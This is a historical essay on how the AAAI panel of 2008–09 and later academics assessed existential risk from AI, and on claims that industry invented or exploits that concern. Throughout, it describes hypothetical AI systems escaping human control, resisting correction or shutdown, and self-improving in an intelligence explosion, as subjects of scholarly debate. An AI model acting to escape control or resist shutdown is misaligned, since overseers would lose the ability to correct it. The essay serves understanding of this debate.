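# Academic scrutiny of existential risk from AI, 2008 to 2015, and the question of commercial influence

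## The dispute over where AI risk concern came from

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Academic computer scientists and philosophers examined this possibility several times between 2008 and 2015, beginning with a panel of the main scholarly society for AI and ending with a conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter. Many critics now say the concern comes from the AI industry. They argue that companies warn of catastrophe to advertise the power of their products or to help win rules that shut out rivals.

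### Who makes the charge

Andrew Ng did much to spread the charge in 2023. Ng co-founded Google Brain, a Google research group, and later led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu. He had sat on the scholarly society's panel of 2008–09. In October 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone may download and modify, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported the remark. TechNewsWorld quoted him from the same interview calling the fear "a weapon for lobbyists".

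That December, Ng told a US Senate forum that licensing and heavy reporting requirements would "pull up the ladder" and protect the market position of the leading companies (*Written Statement of Andrew Ng*). The statement is broader and milder than the interview. In it, Ng lists non-profits that raise money against "phantoms" and individuals who earn speaking fees alongside the large companies, and he acknowledges that some of the people who spread the fear are sincere. He has held to the position since. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that the industry was again stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

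The political version targets one company, Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. In August 2026, after Sacks had left the post, Fortune (2026) reported him repeating the accusation.

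The fullest academic statement is Luccioni and LaCroix's *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026). They draw on the sociological idea of a moral panic, in which public alarm about a group far exceeds the harm it does. Outsiders such as politicians, moralists and the press normally raise the alarm. With AI, they argue, the main people warning of catastrophe are the chief executives, chief scientists and big investors of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anyone who says a product could destroy civilisation also implies that it is powerful, and therefore commercially valuable. The alarm then supports demands for licences, thresholds based on computing power and costly compliance procedures, which a large lab can absorb more easily than a start-up or an open-source project. Luccioni and LaCroix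 qualify this last point, since the benefit to incumbents depends on how lawmakers design the rules. They add that talk of a future system escaping control draws attention away from present disputes about energy, water, labour and data.

The bluntest wording about the concern's origin is in the subtitle of *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay by the science writer Philip Ball. The subtitle describes the destruction of humanity by AI as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Yet Ball dates prominent warnings back to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and writes that the industry capitalised on a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines, so by his own account the industry did not invent the story.

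### Origin and use

Ball's essay treats two claims as one, though they need different evidence. The first is that industry originated the concern, so that there would have been little of it without companies and their money. The second is that industry is using the concern now, wherever it came from. Either or both could be true.

Most of the recent criticism is about how AI companies use the concern over existential risk, rather than where it came from. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) thinks it most likely that executives saw the power of the existential-risk narrative in 2023 and "pushed ahead", which implies that the narrative already existed. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a warning can be real and still work as advertising, "intentional or not". Karpf (2026), who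 also criticizes the companies, rejects the pure marketing explanation in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. He writes that the insiders believe what they say, but that their belief gives nobody else a reason to believe them.

Researchers also disagree about the effects of invoking AI risk today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported the finding that gives their paper its title, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) attributes the prominence of technology executives in policy debates to the power and resources they already had. Neither result is evidence about where the concern began, and nor is the Senate statement, which records the incentives companies had in 2023.

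The main reply to the critics addresses where the concern came from. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) separates three stories about motive (hype for the product, distraction from present harms, and regulatory capture) and calls all of them false. Among other arguments, he notes that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long recorded discussion of strategy against AI risk on 27 October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Alexander writes that Amodei had no job in the technology industry at the time. This is good evidence that Amodei did not adopt the worry to sell Anthropic's products. It is weaker evidence about the concern in general, because DeepMind, another AI company with worried founders, had by then been in business for three years.

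Alexander also points out that AI experts outside the big companies are as worried as those inside. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had made a similar point against Ng in 2023, offering himself as a "data point" that did not fit because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. Such cases are evidence against a conspiracy among current employees, but they cannot show where the concern came from, since independent experts in the 2020s had been exposed to years of company statements. The earlier record is better evidence of its origin.

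A rival account traces the concern to donors. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, holds that the debate "did not arise organically" and credits it largely to a network around effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. It names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried as funders. Philanthropy differs from corporate marketing, but the two can overlap because some donors also invested in AI companies.

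None of these accounts settles whether the risk is real, because a disinterested professor and a company that invents a warning for profit could each turn out to be right or wrong.

### The ideas in dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects, which could happen even if people survive. A 2024 survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites used similar wording, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Ng's best-known estimate is narrower because it leaves out cases in which people survive without any say over their future. For the Senate, he multiplied three guesses: a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1 in 100 chance that other systems fail to stop it, and a 1 in 100 chance that it gains the means to kill everyone. The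 result is 1 in 10 million over a century. He offered the calculation to illustrate a method and presented the inputs as debatable.

The oldest of the ideas is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. A machine that could outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines than people can. Those machines could improve on themselves in turn, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The end point is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument depends on each round of improvement not making the next one much harder, since the process would otherwise slow down instead of running away. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the existential-risk thesis an ideological distraction that helps dominant firms towards regulatory capture. Yet his history of the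 thesis also begins with a statistician, Good, in 1965 and continues with a philosopher, Bostrom, in 2014.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, later took up the idea in lectures and novels. He used the word Singularity for the point at which smarter-than-human machines make the future unpredictable. Vinge focused on the consequence of the mechanism Good had described, which was change so fast that the "human era will be ended". The idea is not in itself a warning, and *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, published in The New York Times in July 2009, described two different responses to it. The inventor Raymond Kurzweil looked forward to longer lives and greater wealth, while Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the prospect plausible and unnerving. People from the technology business, such as Joy, had therefore joined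 the argument before any frontier lab existed, although Sun was not selling AI as the labs now do.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, redirect or switch off AI systems. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a hostile machine. Computer worms that have survived every attempt to remove them, an example scientists gave the newspaper in 2009, are a small case. Loss of control becomes an existential risk only if it is permanent and the systems are important enough to decide humanity's future. The question also reached the profession in this form. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up the panel of 2008–09, its terms of reference included "a review and response" to concerns about losing control of computer-based intelligences, and cited Good and Vinge as writers behind those concerns.

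### Commercial dates and kinds of involvement

Three events mark the arrival of the frontier labs:

- In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London.
- In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind.
- In December 2015 a group that included Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI.

The AAAI panel met in February 2009, the year before DeepMind was founded. The Puerto Rico conference took place in January 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind and eleven months before OpenAI was founded. Anthropic, which Sacks accused, was founded in 2021, after the period covered here.

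Industry was also involved in the early years. Large companies already employed leading AI researchers, and one of them, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened the 2008–09 panel while he was president of AAAI. DeepMind's founders helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. A yes or no answer about whether industry was involved would equate Horvitz's role with that of DeepMind's founders, and both with a company paying for a study, so each episode needs separate answers for four kinds of involvement.

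- Employment concerns who the participants work for. A company salary can shape what a person says, but many researchers hold university and company posts at once or in turn.
- Money concerns who pays for the meeting, the study or the research that follows. A company may pay, and so may a university, a scholarly society or a private donor with or without shares in AI firms.
- Agenda-setting concerns who organises and drafts. The person who picks the speakers and frames the questions has more influence than one guest among many.
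- Endorsement concerns who signs. It is the weakest kind, because a signature on a finished text shows agreement and leaves open who had the idea.

Horvitz worked for Microsoft when he helped set the agenda for the 2009 panel, but this does not show that Microsoft paid for the panel or wanted any particular finding from it.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If the concern began with industry, company staff and money should appear first, and academics should take it up later. If it arose independently, the order should be reversed. A third possibility is that companies did have an interest in the matter in 2009, but stood to benefit if people were calm about AI risk.

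| Hypothesis | Who raises the alarm first | Where company staff and money appear | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry origin | Company staff and people they fund | At the start, mainly as funders and organisers of the alarm | Developed warnings from academics without company ties, before the labs existed |
| Independent origin | Academics and writers outside the companies | Late, growing towards 2015 | Company money or drafting behind the earliest warnings |
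| Commercial reassurance | Outsiders, with company researchers replying | Early, on the sceptical side | Company researchers as worried as their academic colleagues, or more so |

The order of events is an imperfect test of whether commercial interests caused the concern. Good's 1965 article shows that the idea is older than the labs, but an old idea can attract little attention until somebody pays to spread it, so the growth of the concern needs explaining as well as its origin. It is also possible that the concern led to the companies. If people founded AI firms because they already feared superintelligence, company names would fill the later record even though commercial interests had not started the concern.

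The reassurance hypothesis fits how industries under suspicion usually behave. Kayser-Bril recalls that tobacco companies responded to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, and that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, which is why he finds the AI companies' warnings strange. Some technology companies have also played down the risks. In 2017 John Giannandrea, then head of search and AI at Google, complained of "unwarranted hype" and dismissed fears of an AI apocalypse (Huddleston, 2017, *Google’s AI Chief Is ‘Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse’*).

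The evidence of a commercial motive in 2009 is suggestive at most. Horvitz told The New York Times that the profession would sooner or later have to make some statement, "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people very concerned about intelligent machines. In the same article, Paul Berg, the biochemist who organised a 1975 meeting on the hazards of genetic engineering, urged scientists to engage the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food. A company with AI products to sell would have welcomed that advice, but so would a university department with no products, because public alarm also threatens grants and research freedom. Scepticism among the panellists would therefore point to a commercial motive only if those with company jobs were noticeably less worried than those without.

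## The AAAI panel of 2008–09 and its sceptical findings

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, commissioned a study of how advances in AI might affect society over the long term. Twenty-five researchers took part, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. In August 2009 the two chairs published an interim report. The panel doubted that AI would bring about an intelligence explosion or escape human control on a large scale, but it still recommended research on some of the technical questions behind those fears. Two of its three subgroups worked on more practical matters such as privacy, crime and legal liability.

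### The commission and its terms

Horvitz was a principal researcher and research area manager at Microsoft Research, according to the note accompanying his presidential address to AAAI, *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*. He studied how machines can reason and act with incomplete knowledge and limited computing time. Selman was a computer science professor, so a company researcher and an academic shared control of the panel's agenda and the wording of its report.

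Horvitz said he was responding to ideas spreading outside the profession. He told The New York Times that in the previous five to eight years technologists had begun "replacing religion", with ideas somewhat like the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful out of the world. Grosz and Stone, who had both been on the panel, wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that Horvitz intended a "largely field-internal reflection" on the state of AI.

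AAAI published the panel's terms of reference on its website. The panellists were to consider what successes AI might have and when, including machines that might match or surpass human intelligence in various respects. They were to judge whether such successes could disrupt society, and to respond to the fear of losing control. The terms also covered legal, ethical and socioeconomic questions and changes in how people relate to computers. Finally, AAAI asked what researchers could do in advance, including whether guidelines for research would be valuable and whether policies might "constrain or bias" the behaviour of autonomous systems.

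The panel had a real mandate to examine loss of control, though the wording leaned towards reassurance. AAAI described the subject as "anxieties" about the future, asked the panel to sort myths from potential realities, and discussed Good and Vinge alongside popular films and Isaac Asimov's robot stories. But it left open whether the concerns were valid, and attributed them to scientists as well as the public.

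Horvitz and Selman were less generous on this last point in the interim report. They introduced the concerns as those of "lay people", popularised by decades of science fiction. They named Asimov and Kurzweil, but discussed the intelligence explosion without naming Good or Vinge. Neither document traces the alarm to AI companies. In 2008 and 2009 the leaders of the profession saw it as coming from futurists, novelists, film-makers and a few scientists. This is evidence against an industry origin, but it shows only how the matter looked to them.

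### Panellists, employers and money

AAAI's list of panellists omits their employers, so the affiliations have to come from other sources. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the programme entry for a public session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, gives eight. A list of AAAI officers in that conference's proceedings gives two more. Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), a post on a computer science blog, identifies David McAllester as head of TTI-Chicago, a graduate institute whose parent university in Japan was founded by Toyota.

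The evidence for the affiliations of Barbara Grosz, Peter Stone and Margaret Boden dates from several years after the panel. Grosz and Stone named their employers themselves in 2018, and the Future of Life Institute (2017) listed Boden under Sussex. For nine others, the table gives the university usually associated with them at the time, but no dated listing confirms it. A dash means no known company tie, but does not rule out consulting, shares or a start-up, all of which are common among computer scientists.

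| Panellist | Employer in 2008–09 | Known company tie | Evidence for employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Horvitz (co-chair) | Microsoft Research | Employee | 2009 listing |
| Tom Dean | Google | Employee; Brown University professor until 2007 | Undated biography |
| Sebastian Thrun | Stanford University and Google | At Google from 2007 | Later biographies |
| Oren Etzioni | University of Washington | Founder of Farecast, which Microsoft bought in 2008 | No dated listing |
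| David McAllester | TTI-Chicago | Toyota founded the institute's parent university | 2009 blog post |
| David Waltz | Columbia University | Formerly at NEC | 2009 listing |
| Bart Selman (co-chair) | Cornell University | – | 2009 listing |
| Tom Dietterich | Oregon State University | – | 2009 listing |
| Alan Mackworth | University of British Columbia | – | 2009 listing |
| Sheila McIlraith | University of Toronto | – | 2009 listing |
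| Tom Mitchell | Carnegie Mellon University | – | 2009 listing |
| David Parkes | Harvard University | – | 2009 listing |
| Edwina Rissland | University of Massachusetts Amherst | – | 2009 listing |
| Milind Tambe | University of Southern California | – | 2009 listing |
| Margaret Boden | University of Sussex | – | 2017 listing |
| Barbara Grosz | Harvard University | – | 2018 article |
| Peter Stone | University of Texas at Austin | – | 2018 article |
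| Craig Boutilier | University of Toronto | – | No dated listing |
| Greg Cooper | University of Pittsburgh | – | No dated listing |
| Toru Ishida | Kyoto University | – | No dated listing |
| Sarit Kraus | Bar-Ilan University | – | No dated listing |
| Andrew Ng | Stanford University | – (joined Google in 2011) | No dated listing |
| Diana Spears | University of Wyoming | – | No dated listing |
| Manuela Veloso | Carnegie Mellon University | – | No dated listing |
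| Michael Wellman | University of Michigan | – | No dated listing |

Horvitz and Dean are the two who clearly worked for companies. In a biography on Brown University's website, Dean describes himself as a full-time research scientist at Google who still considered Brown his academic home and kept an adjunct post there.

Thrun is harder to classify. Google acquired VuTool, a Stanford research project that became Street View, in 2007, according to Stanford University's *Sebastian Thrun*. DeepAI's *Sebastian Thrun* dates his time at Google from 2007 to 2014, and an encyclopedia entry, *Sebastian Thrun*, describes him as joining on sabbatical with several Stanford students. All three are later accounts, and the last two are weak sources, but they agree that he had ties to both Stanford and Google when the panel met.

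Ng and Etzioni were both professors when they sat on the panel. Ng had not yet taken the jobs at Google and Baidu for which he is now known. Etzioni had founded companies while teaching, including the airfare-prediction service Farecast, which Microsoft had just bought.

At most three of the 25 panellists were working for a company with a large stake in AI. AAAI's own leadership was also mostly academic. Of the sixteen people on its list of officers for 2009, eleven worked for universities, three for companies and two for government laboratories. By head count the study was mostly academic, but one of the three company researchers commissioned it, helped to run it and co-wrote the result.

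Neither AAAI's web page nor the interim report names a funder. The study probably cost little, since it consisted of emails, telephone calls and one short meeting. AAAI commissioned the study and organised the meeting, so its own budget is the most likely source, but no document confirms this. Microsoft Research lists the interim report among its publications, but this is weak evidence of sponsorship because research laboratories routinely list what their staff write. Microsoft may have contributed Horvitz's working time, a common form of support for scientists who hold office in a scholarly society.

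The panel did not include Vinge, Kurzweil or Bill Joy, whose predictions it was assessing. Wallach and Allen (2009) pointed out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that it also had no members from machine ethics, the field that studies how to build moral decision-making into machines. Both worked in that field and had just published a book on it. The panel's scepticism was therefore the judgement of leading AI researchers on claims made mostly by outsiders.

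### From email to an interim report

The panellists talked by email and telephone for several months before meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February 2009, while The New York Times put it on 25 February. AAAI's dates are more likely to be right because it ran the meeting. The newspaper described the meeting as private. AAAI's group photograph shows nineteen attendees, including Horvitz, Dean, Thrun and Ng, but not Etzioni, Grosz, Ishida, Kraus, Mackworth or Stone.

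Horvitz and Selman first presented highlights in public on 15 July, in a one-hour session at the joint conference in Pasadena with six other panellists, all employed by universities. The interim report followed in August, with a note that the final report was still to come. The final report seems never to have appeared. The academic book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the interim report in 2012, and the text still described the final version as not yet issued. In 2018 Grosz and Stone referred readers to AAAI's original web page for the findings.

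The panel's conclusions therefore survive mainly in a short summary by its two chairs. The summary records no votes and attributes no view to any individual, so it cannot show whether the panellists with company jobs were less worried than the professors, as the idea of commercial reassurance predicts.

### Three subgroups under changing names

AAAI's web page lists three focus groups. McAllester chaired "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", Tambe chaired "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", and Waltz chaired "Ethical and Legal Challenges". In the interim report, Tambe's group appears under the heading "Shorter-Term Challenges". Grosz's 2015 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, combine the two titles as "Potential Disruptive Advances Over the Short-term" and name Tambe as chair, so this was almost certainly one group whose title changed.

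The change matters because a group on shorter-term challenges would have had little reason to ask when machines might reach human-level ability, a question that a group on the nature and timing of disruptive advances could have asked. The interim report contains no estimate of when AI might achieve anything in particular, although the terms of reference included timing. McAllester's group also lost the word "Guidelines" from its title, and the chairs offered no guidelines for research. They may have been saving both subjects for the final report.

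### Scepticism about radical outcomes

McAllester's subgroup reviewed popular expectations about the long-term future of AI. Its members thought that the public, science fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the many smaller opportunities and problems of using AI. They distinguished a utopian story, which they associated with Kurzweil, from a catastrophic one in which people lose control of robots. They thought both stories frighten people because both involve radical change and often rest on the idea that humans will lose control of the intelligences they create.

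The central finding in AAAI's interim report is one of "overall skepticism" about three things:

- the prospect of an intelligence explosion
- a "coming singularity"
- the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.

The wording is qualified. "Overall" implies that not everyone agreed, and "large-scale" excludes smaller failures of control, which the panel took seriously elsewhere. The chairs wrote of the "low likelihood" of radical outcomes, without giving a probability or a date, and did not call any of the three impossible.

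They also gave very little argument for this judgement. The interim report recommends sharing the rationale for scientists' "overall comfort" with the public, but does not give that rationale. The closest it comes is a later passage in which the chairs described the field's progress as "relatively graceful" and noted that AI scientists themselves found it somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a good reason to think that an intelligence explosion is not close, but a weaker reason to think that one will never happen, because Good's argument does not depend on when the process starts.

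The AI researcher Itamar Arel made a related criticism in a reply published with the 2012 reprint. He thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. Without one, he argued, researchers fall back on a narrow idea of AI, but a breakthrough "may very well occur in the not so distant future". He thought it wiser to assume that human-level machines were plausible and to ask how people would keep control of them.

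The source of the warnings also influenced the panel. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a 2015 talk, Selman recalled a general feeling that developments called for careful study but no urgent action. He said the warnings had come from outside AI, and the panellists felt that they were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". His account is evidence that AI researchers in 2009 treated the concern as coming from outside their field, and it suggests that they may have discounted the warnings partly because of who was making them.

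Despite their doubts, the panellists had a "shared sense" that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable. Verifying a system means establishing, by proof or systematic analysis, that its behaviour will stay within a known range. Testing alone cannot show this for a complex system, because nobody can try every situation it might meet. Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, recalled that the study had reviewed existing work on methods that resembled modern, more formal versions of Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. He listed logical theorem proving, decision theory and program verification as tools for extending this work, and wrote that advances would bear on concerns about losing control.

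A second proposal had narrower support. "Some panelists" wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish between classes of accelerating intelligence. The chairs wrote that this technical work would probably improve understanding of how likely such events were and what risks each variant carried.

McAllester's subgroup also suggested telling people and organisations outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely. It proposed explaining why scientists were comfortable, describing the benefits of AI and drawing attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on. But if researchers still needed to define an intelligence explosion before they could properly assess its likelihood, as the call for better definitions implied, they were not in a strong position to assure the public that one was unlikely.

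The outreach proposal is the part of the interim report that best fits a commercial motive to reassure the public, though universities also had reasons to do so. It came from a subgroup whose chair, an academic, told Computational Complexity that he expected the Singularity to happen eventually. The same subgroup also supported research into verification and intelligence explosions, which is harder to explain as public relations.

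Grosz remembered a more divided panel. The findings in her 2015 slides include "differences of opinion within AI community" about disruption, loss of control and dystopian or utopian futures. The slides also mention technical surprises that might produce a jump in capabilities, giving deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) as the example. Neither point is in the interim report. Deep learning had become famous by 2015, so hindsight may have influenced the example. The disagreement is easier to believe, since the chairs' phrase "overall skepticism" did not imply unanimity, and some panellists signed the 2015 open letter.

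### Privacy, crime, liability and simulated emotion

The panel's members generally felt "deep enthusiasm and optimism" and expected AI to bring great benefits in areas such as healthcare, transport, education, commerce and scientific research. They wanted to find the "rough edges" where AI would meet society and direct research towards them.

Tambe's subgroup started with privacy. Online services must learn about people to personalise what they offer, and the more they learn, the more they can expose. The subgroup thought AI methods were a promising way to protect privacy while still allowing personalisation, and favoured intensifying research on the problem.

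The panel also wanted more work on cooperation between people and machines. It said systems should complement human abilities, pass control smoothly between automated reasoning and a human operator, and be able to explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainty. These recommendations address the question of control on a small scale. Horvitz later cited China Airlines flight 006 as an example of the trouble that can arise when control passes between an automated system and people. Vinge, the author most closely associated with the Singularity, agreed with the panel about collaboration in his reply to the 2012 reprint of the interim report. He considered better software and hardware for collaboration the most important means of securing a good outcome.

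The subgroup's warning about crime is the most specific in the interim report. Criminals, organisations or hostile governments might build malware that learns and reasons. It could draw on the growing number of channels that carry information about people, study a person or organisation over a long period, and then secretly carry out a damaging attack. The chairs knew of no such case, but they advised investment in security, cryptography, intrusion detection and user modelling (how software builds a picture of its user) "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

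The panel thus accepted that a danger can deserve preparation before anyone has seen it happen, but it applied this principle more fully to malware than to loss of control. The difference was arguably reasonable, because worms and viruses already existed, criminals had obvious motives, and researchers could see how existing learning methods would make attacks worse. No one yet had a machine that could redesign itself. But a low probability does not by itself justify less preparation, because the harm from losing control could be much larger. The chairs did not compare the sizes of the two harms.

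Waltz's subgroup studied ethics and law. Its members expected autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to one day make high-stakes decisions, or advise people on them, in areas such as medical therapy and weapons targeting. They asked whether existing law could handle such systems. The hard case was liability when a system causes serious harm through behaviour nobody foresaw. Responsibility normally depends on what someone did or should have anticipated, and when a system makes its own decisions, the harm is less directly tied to any person's choice. The subgroup recommended more research with legal scholars, ethicists and psychologists, but no change in the law.

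The psychologists were to help with simulated emotion. Designers were learning to build virtual characters and robots that seem to have feelings and a personality, and the subgroup asked what follows when a machine appears to care for someone but feels nothing. Horvitz had a direct interest in the question. The New York Times reported that he had recently demonstrated a voice-based system he had designed, which asked patients about their symptoms and expressed sympathy when they answered.

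The interim report contains no finding on employment, although the terms of reference included socioeconomic questions and the newspaper reported that the panellists had discussed threats to jobs.

### The comparison with 1975

Asilomar is famous among scientists for a 1975 meeting of molecular biologists. They had recently learned to combine genetic material from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA, and some feared the results could endanger public health. Scientists had halted certain experiments while they considered the hazards. The meeting led to safety guidelines under which the research could continue.

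Horvitz and Selman chose the site partly for its association with the biologists' earlier meeting there. Their main reason, they wrote in the AAAI interim report, was that Asilomar was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". In their view, both meetings aimed for scientists to take responsibility for the social effects of their work. They also hoped to produce a report that was as crisp and digestible as the biologists' and that both scientists and the public could read.

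"However, the symbolism stops there," the chairs wrote. The biologists had faced an urgent problem, with a new and rapidly developing technique and a moratorium on their research. AI had advanced steadily over decades, and more slowly than its researchers had hoped. The chairs did see reasons for attention. AI methods were improving, companies and other organisations were using them sooner and on a larger scale, people were coming to rely on automation, and software toolkits were making advanced methods available to developers outside the research community. But some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts. The chairs gave the example of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

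The difference in urgency helps to explain why the biologists left Asilomar with rules, while the AI panel proposed research, vigilance and public communication, but no restrictions on anybody's work. Horvitz did mention one possible restriction to The New York Times, that some research might take place in a high-security laboratory, much as biologists contain dangerous organisms. The interim report does not include the idea.

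Looking back in 2015, Selman gave a different reason why the comparison with recombinant DNA experiments fails, one that does not depend on how fast AI is advancing. Those experiments posed an immediate risk to researchers and the population, which physical containment and a ban on certain experiments largely addressed. AI cannot be contained in the same way. He thought researchers could perhaps agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the technologies inside them, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars and automated trading also need autonomous systems.

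## How the panel's conclusion was reported and disputed

Most people first heard of the AAAI panel from a New York Times article by the technology reporter John Markoff, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". It appeared on 25 July 2009, ten days after the public session in Pasadena and before the chairs had published their interim report. The headline poorly reflected the panel's views. Over the next three years, people inside and outside the panel disputed its conclusion.

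### The headline and the story

Markoff began with a group of computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by AI, who were debating limits on research that might lead to people losing control of their machines. The newspaper captioned a photograph of a robot that could plug itself in with "Servant now, master later?" Further down, Markoff reported that the researchers had "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences" and the idea that intelligence might arise by itself on the internet. They agreed that nobody was close to building Hal, the computer that takes over a spaceship in the film *2001*. They worried mostly about more immediate problems. They expected robots that kill autonomously very soon, if such robots did not already exist, and they discussed lost jobs and criminals who might use synthetic speech to pass as human.

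The two ideas in Markoff's sentence differ somewhat from those in the interim report. A single centralised superintelligence is only one possible result of an intelligence explosion, and an internet that becomes intelligent on its own is a different idea. The only evidence that the panel doubted Good's mechanism therefore comes from its chairs.

Markoff's opening had more basis than the interim report suggests. Horvitz had mentioned high-security laboratories, and his slides of December 2016 list research guidelines and the "relevance of containment" among the panel's longer-term findings. The panellists probably discussed restrictions, and the chairs left that discussion out of their summary.

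The computer scientist Lance Fortnow complained on his blog, Computational Complexity, that Markoff's article "read a bit like a bad science fiction story". Another blogger, in *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* (2009), concluded from it that the panel had passed over superhuman AI in favour of near-term issues, and lost interest. Two weeks later the blogger found the terms of reference on AAAI's website, thought them "more ambitious" than the article had suggested, and was impressed.

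The article also gave Horvitz's motive for the study, "the rising voice of the technorati" (the technology world's prominent commentators), and reported that he compared their ideas with the Rapture. The comparison suggests that Horvitz saw part of his task as correcting a kind of faith. But he also told Markoff that the panel wanted to steer research away from a "technological catastrophe". A comment under the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* says that Horvitz told Markoff about Good, whom the interim report does not name. The blogger took the comment to be from Markoff himself.

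Markoff cites Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as someone whose mind the meeting changed. Mitchell said he had arrived "very optimistic" about AI and believing that Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil were "far off in their predictions". He said the meeting made him want to be more outspoken, above all about the vast amounts of personal data that organisations were collecting. He did not say that he now shared Joy's fears or Kurzweil's hopes.

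### McAllester's chain reaction

The clearest dissent came from David McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup on control. In a post of 31 July 2009, Fortnow described a conversation in which McAllester said he expected two milestones. The first was "operational sentience", when people could easily converse with computers. McAllester thought people would notice it when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. The second was the "AI chain reaction", in which a computer turns itself into a better one, which then does the same. He declined to predict when the Singularity would come. He thought it might be only about twenty years away, and he was sure it would come eventually.

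Good's intelligence explosion began with a machine that already outdid people at every intellectual task. McAllester thought computers would match the full range of human abilities only with the help of a chain reaction of self-improvement, which would therefore have to begin in a machine still inferior to people in some ways. If he was right, the wide gap between the AI of 2009 and human-level ability was a poor guide to how soon the chain reaction might start.

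Fortnow disagreed with McAllester, whose arguments, he wrote, assumed that "humans are just fancy computers". Fortnow believed that people have a self-awareness and a way of reasoning that no machine can reach. He did not base his objection on slow progress.

McAllester repeated his view in an email that his correspondent published in 2011 with McAllester's permission. He wrote that "many people" had supported the wording of the interim report. He personally thought that the possibility of a chain reaction in the next few decades "should not be dismissed", and added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen."

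McAllester, who led the review of these scenarios, did not share the scepticism in its published findings. He disagreed about how likely the chain reaction was, but he gave no sign of thinking it dangerous and was trying to bring it about. His dissent is therefore not evidence that panellists privately feared a catastrophe.

Horvitz's own view was also less settled than the one in the text he had co-written. In a 2011 interview on the American public radio network NPR, he doubted that a virtual receptionist could ever lead to something that takes over the world, and compared the idea to a kite evolving into a 747 on its own. But when asked whether he found the Singularity ridiculous, he said no, and that he had "mixed feelings". In his 2016 slides, he summarised the panel's view as "Differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence" and did not mention overall scepticism. Grosz had used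 similar language in her 2015 slides, but the two sets share so much material that they probably amount to one recollection.

### The missing rationale and final report

McAllester's subgroup had wanted to share with the public the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort". Readers who took AI risk seriously looked for those reasons and complained that they could find none. A correspondent had asked McAllester whether there had been any progress in sharing them. McAllester described in his reply how much support the wording had, but gave no argument for it.

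The final report would have been the natural place for one. In the terms of reference, AAAI had promised that the panel would address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". No final report appears to exist. In 2026 AAAI's page on the study still had only the chairs' summary, the slides from Pasadena and Markoff's article. The link to the summary now reads "Report from the Panel Chairs", without the word "interim". Nobody involved seems to have publicly explained the lack of a final report. Horvitz's term as president ended in 2009, and the study may have lost momentum.

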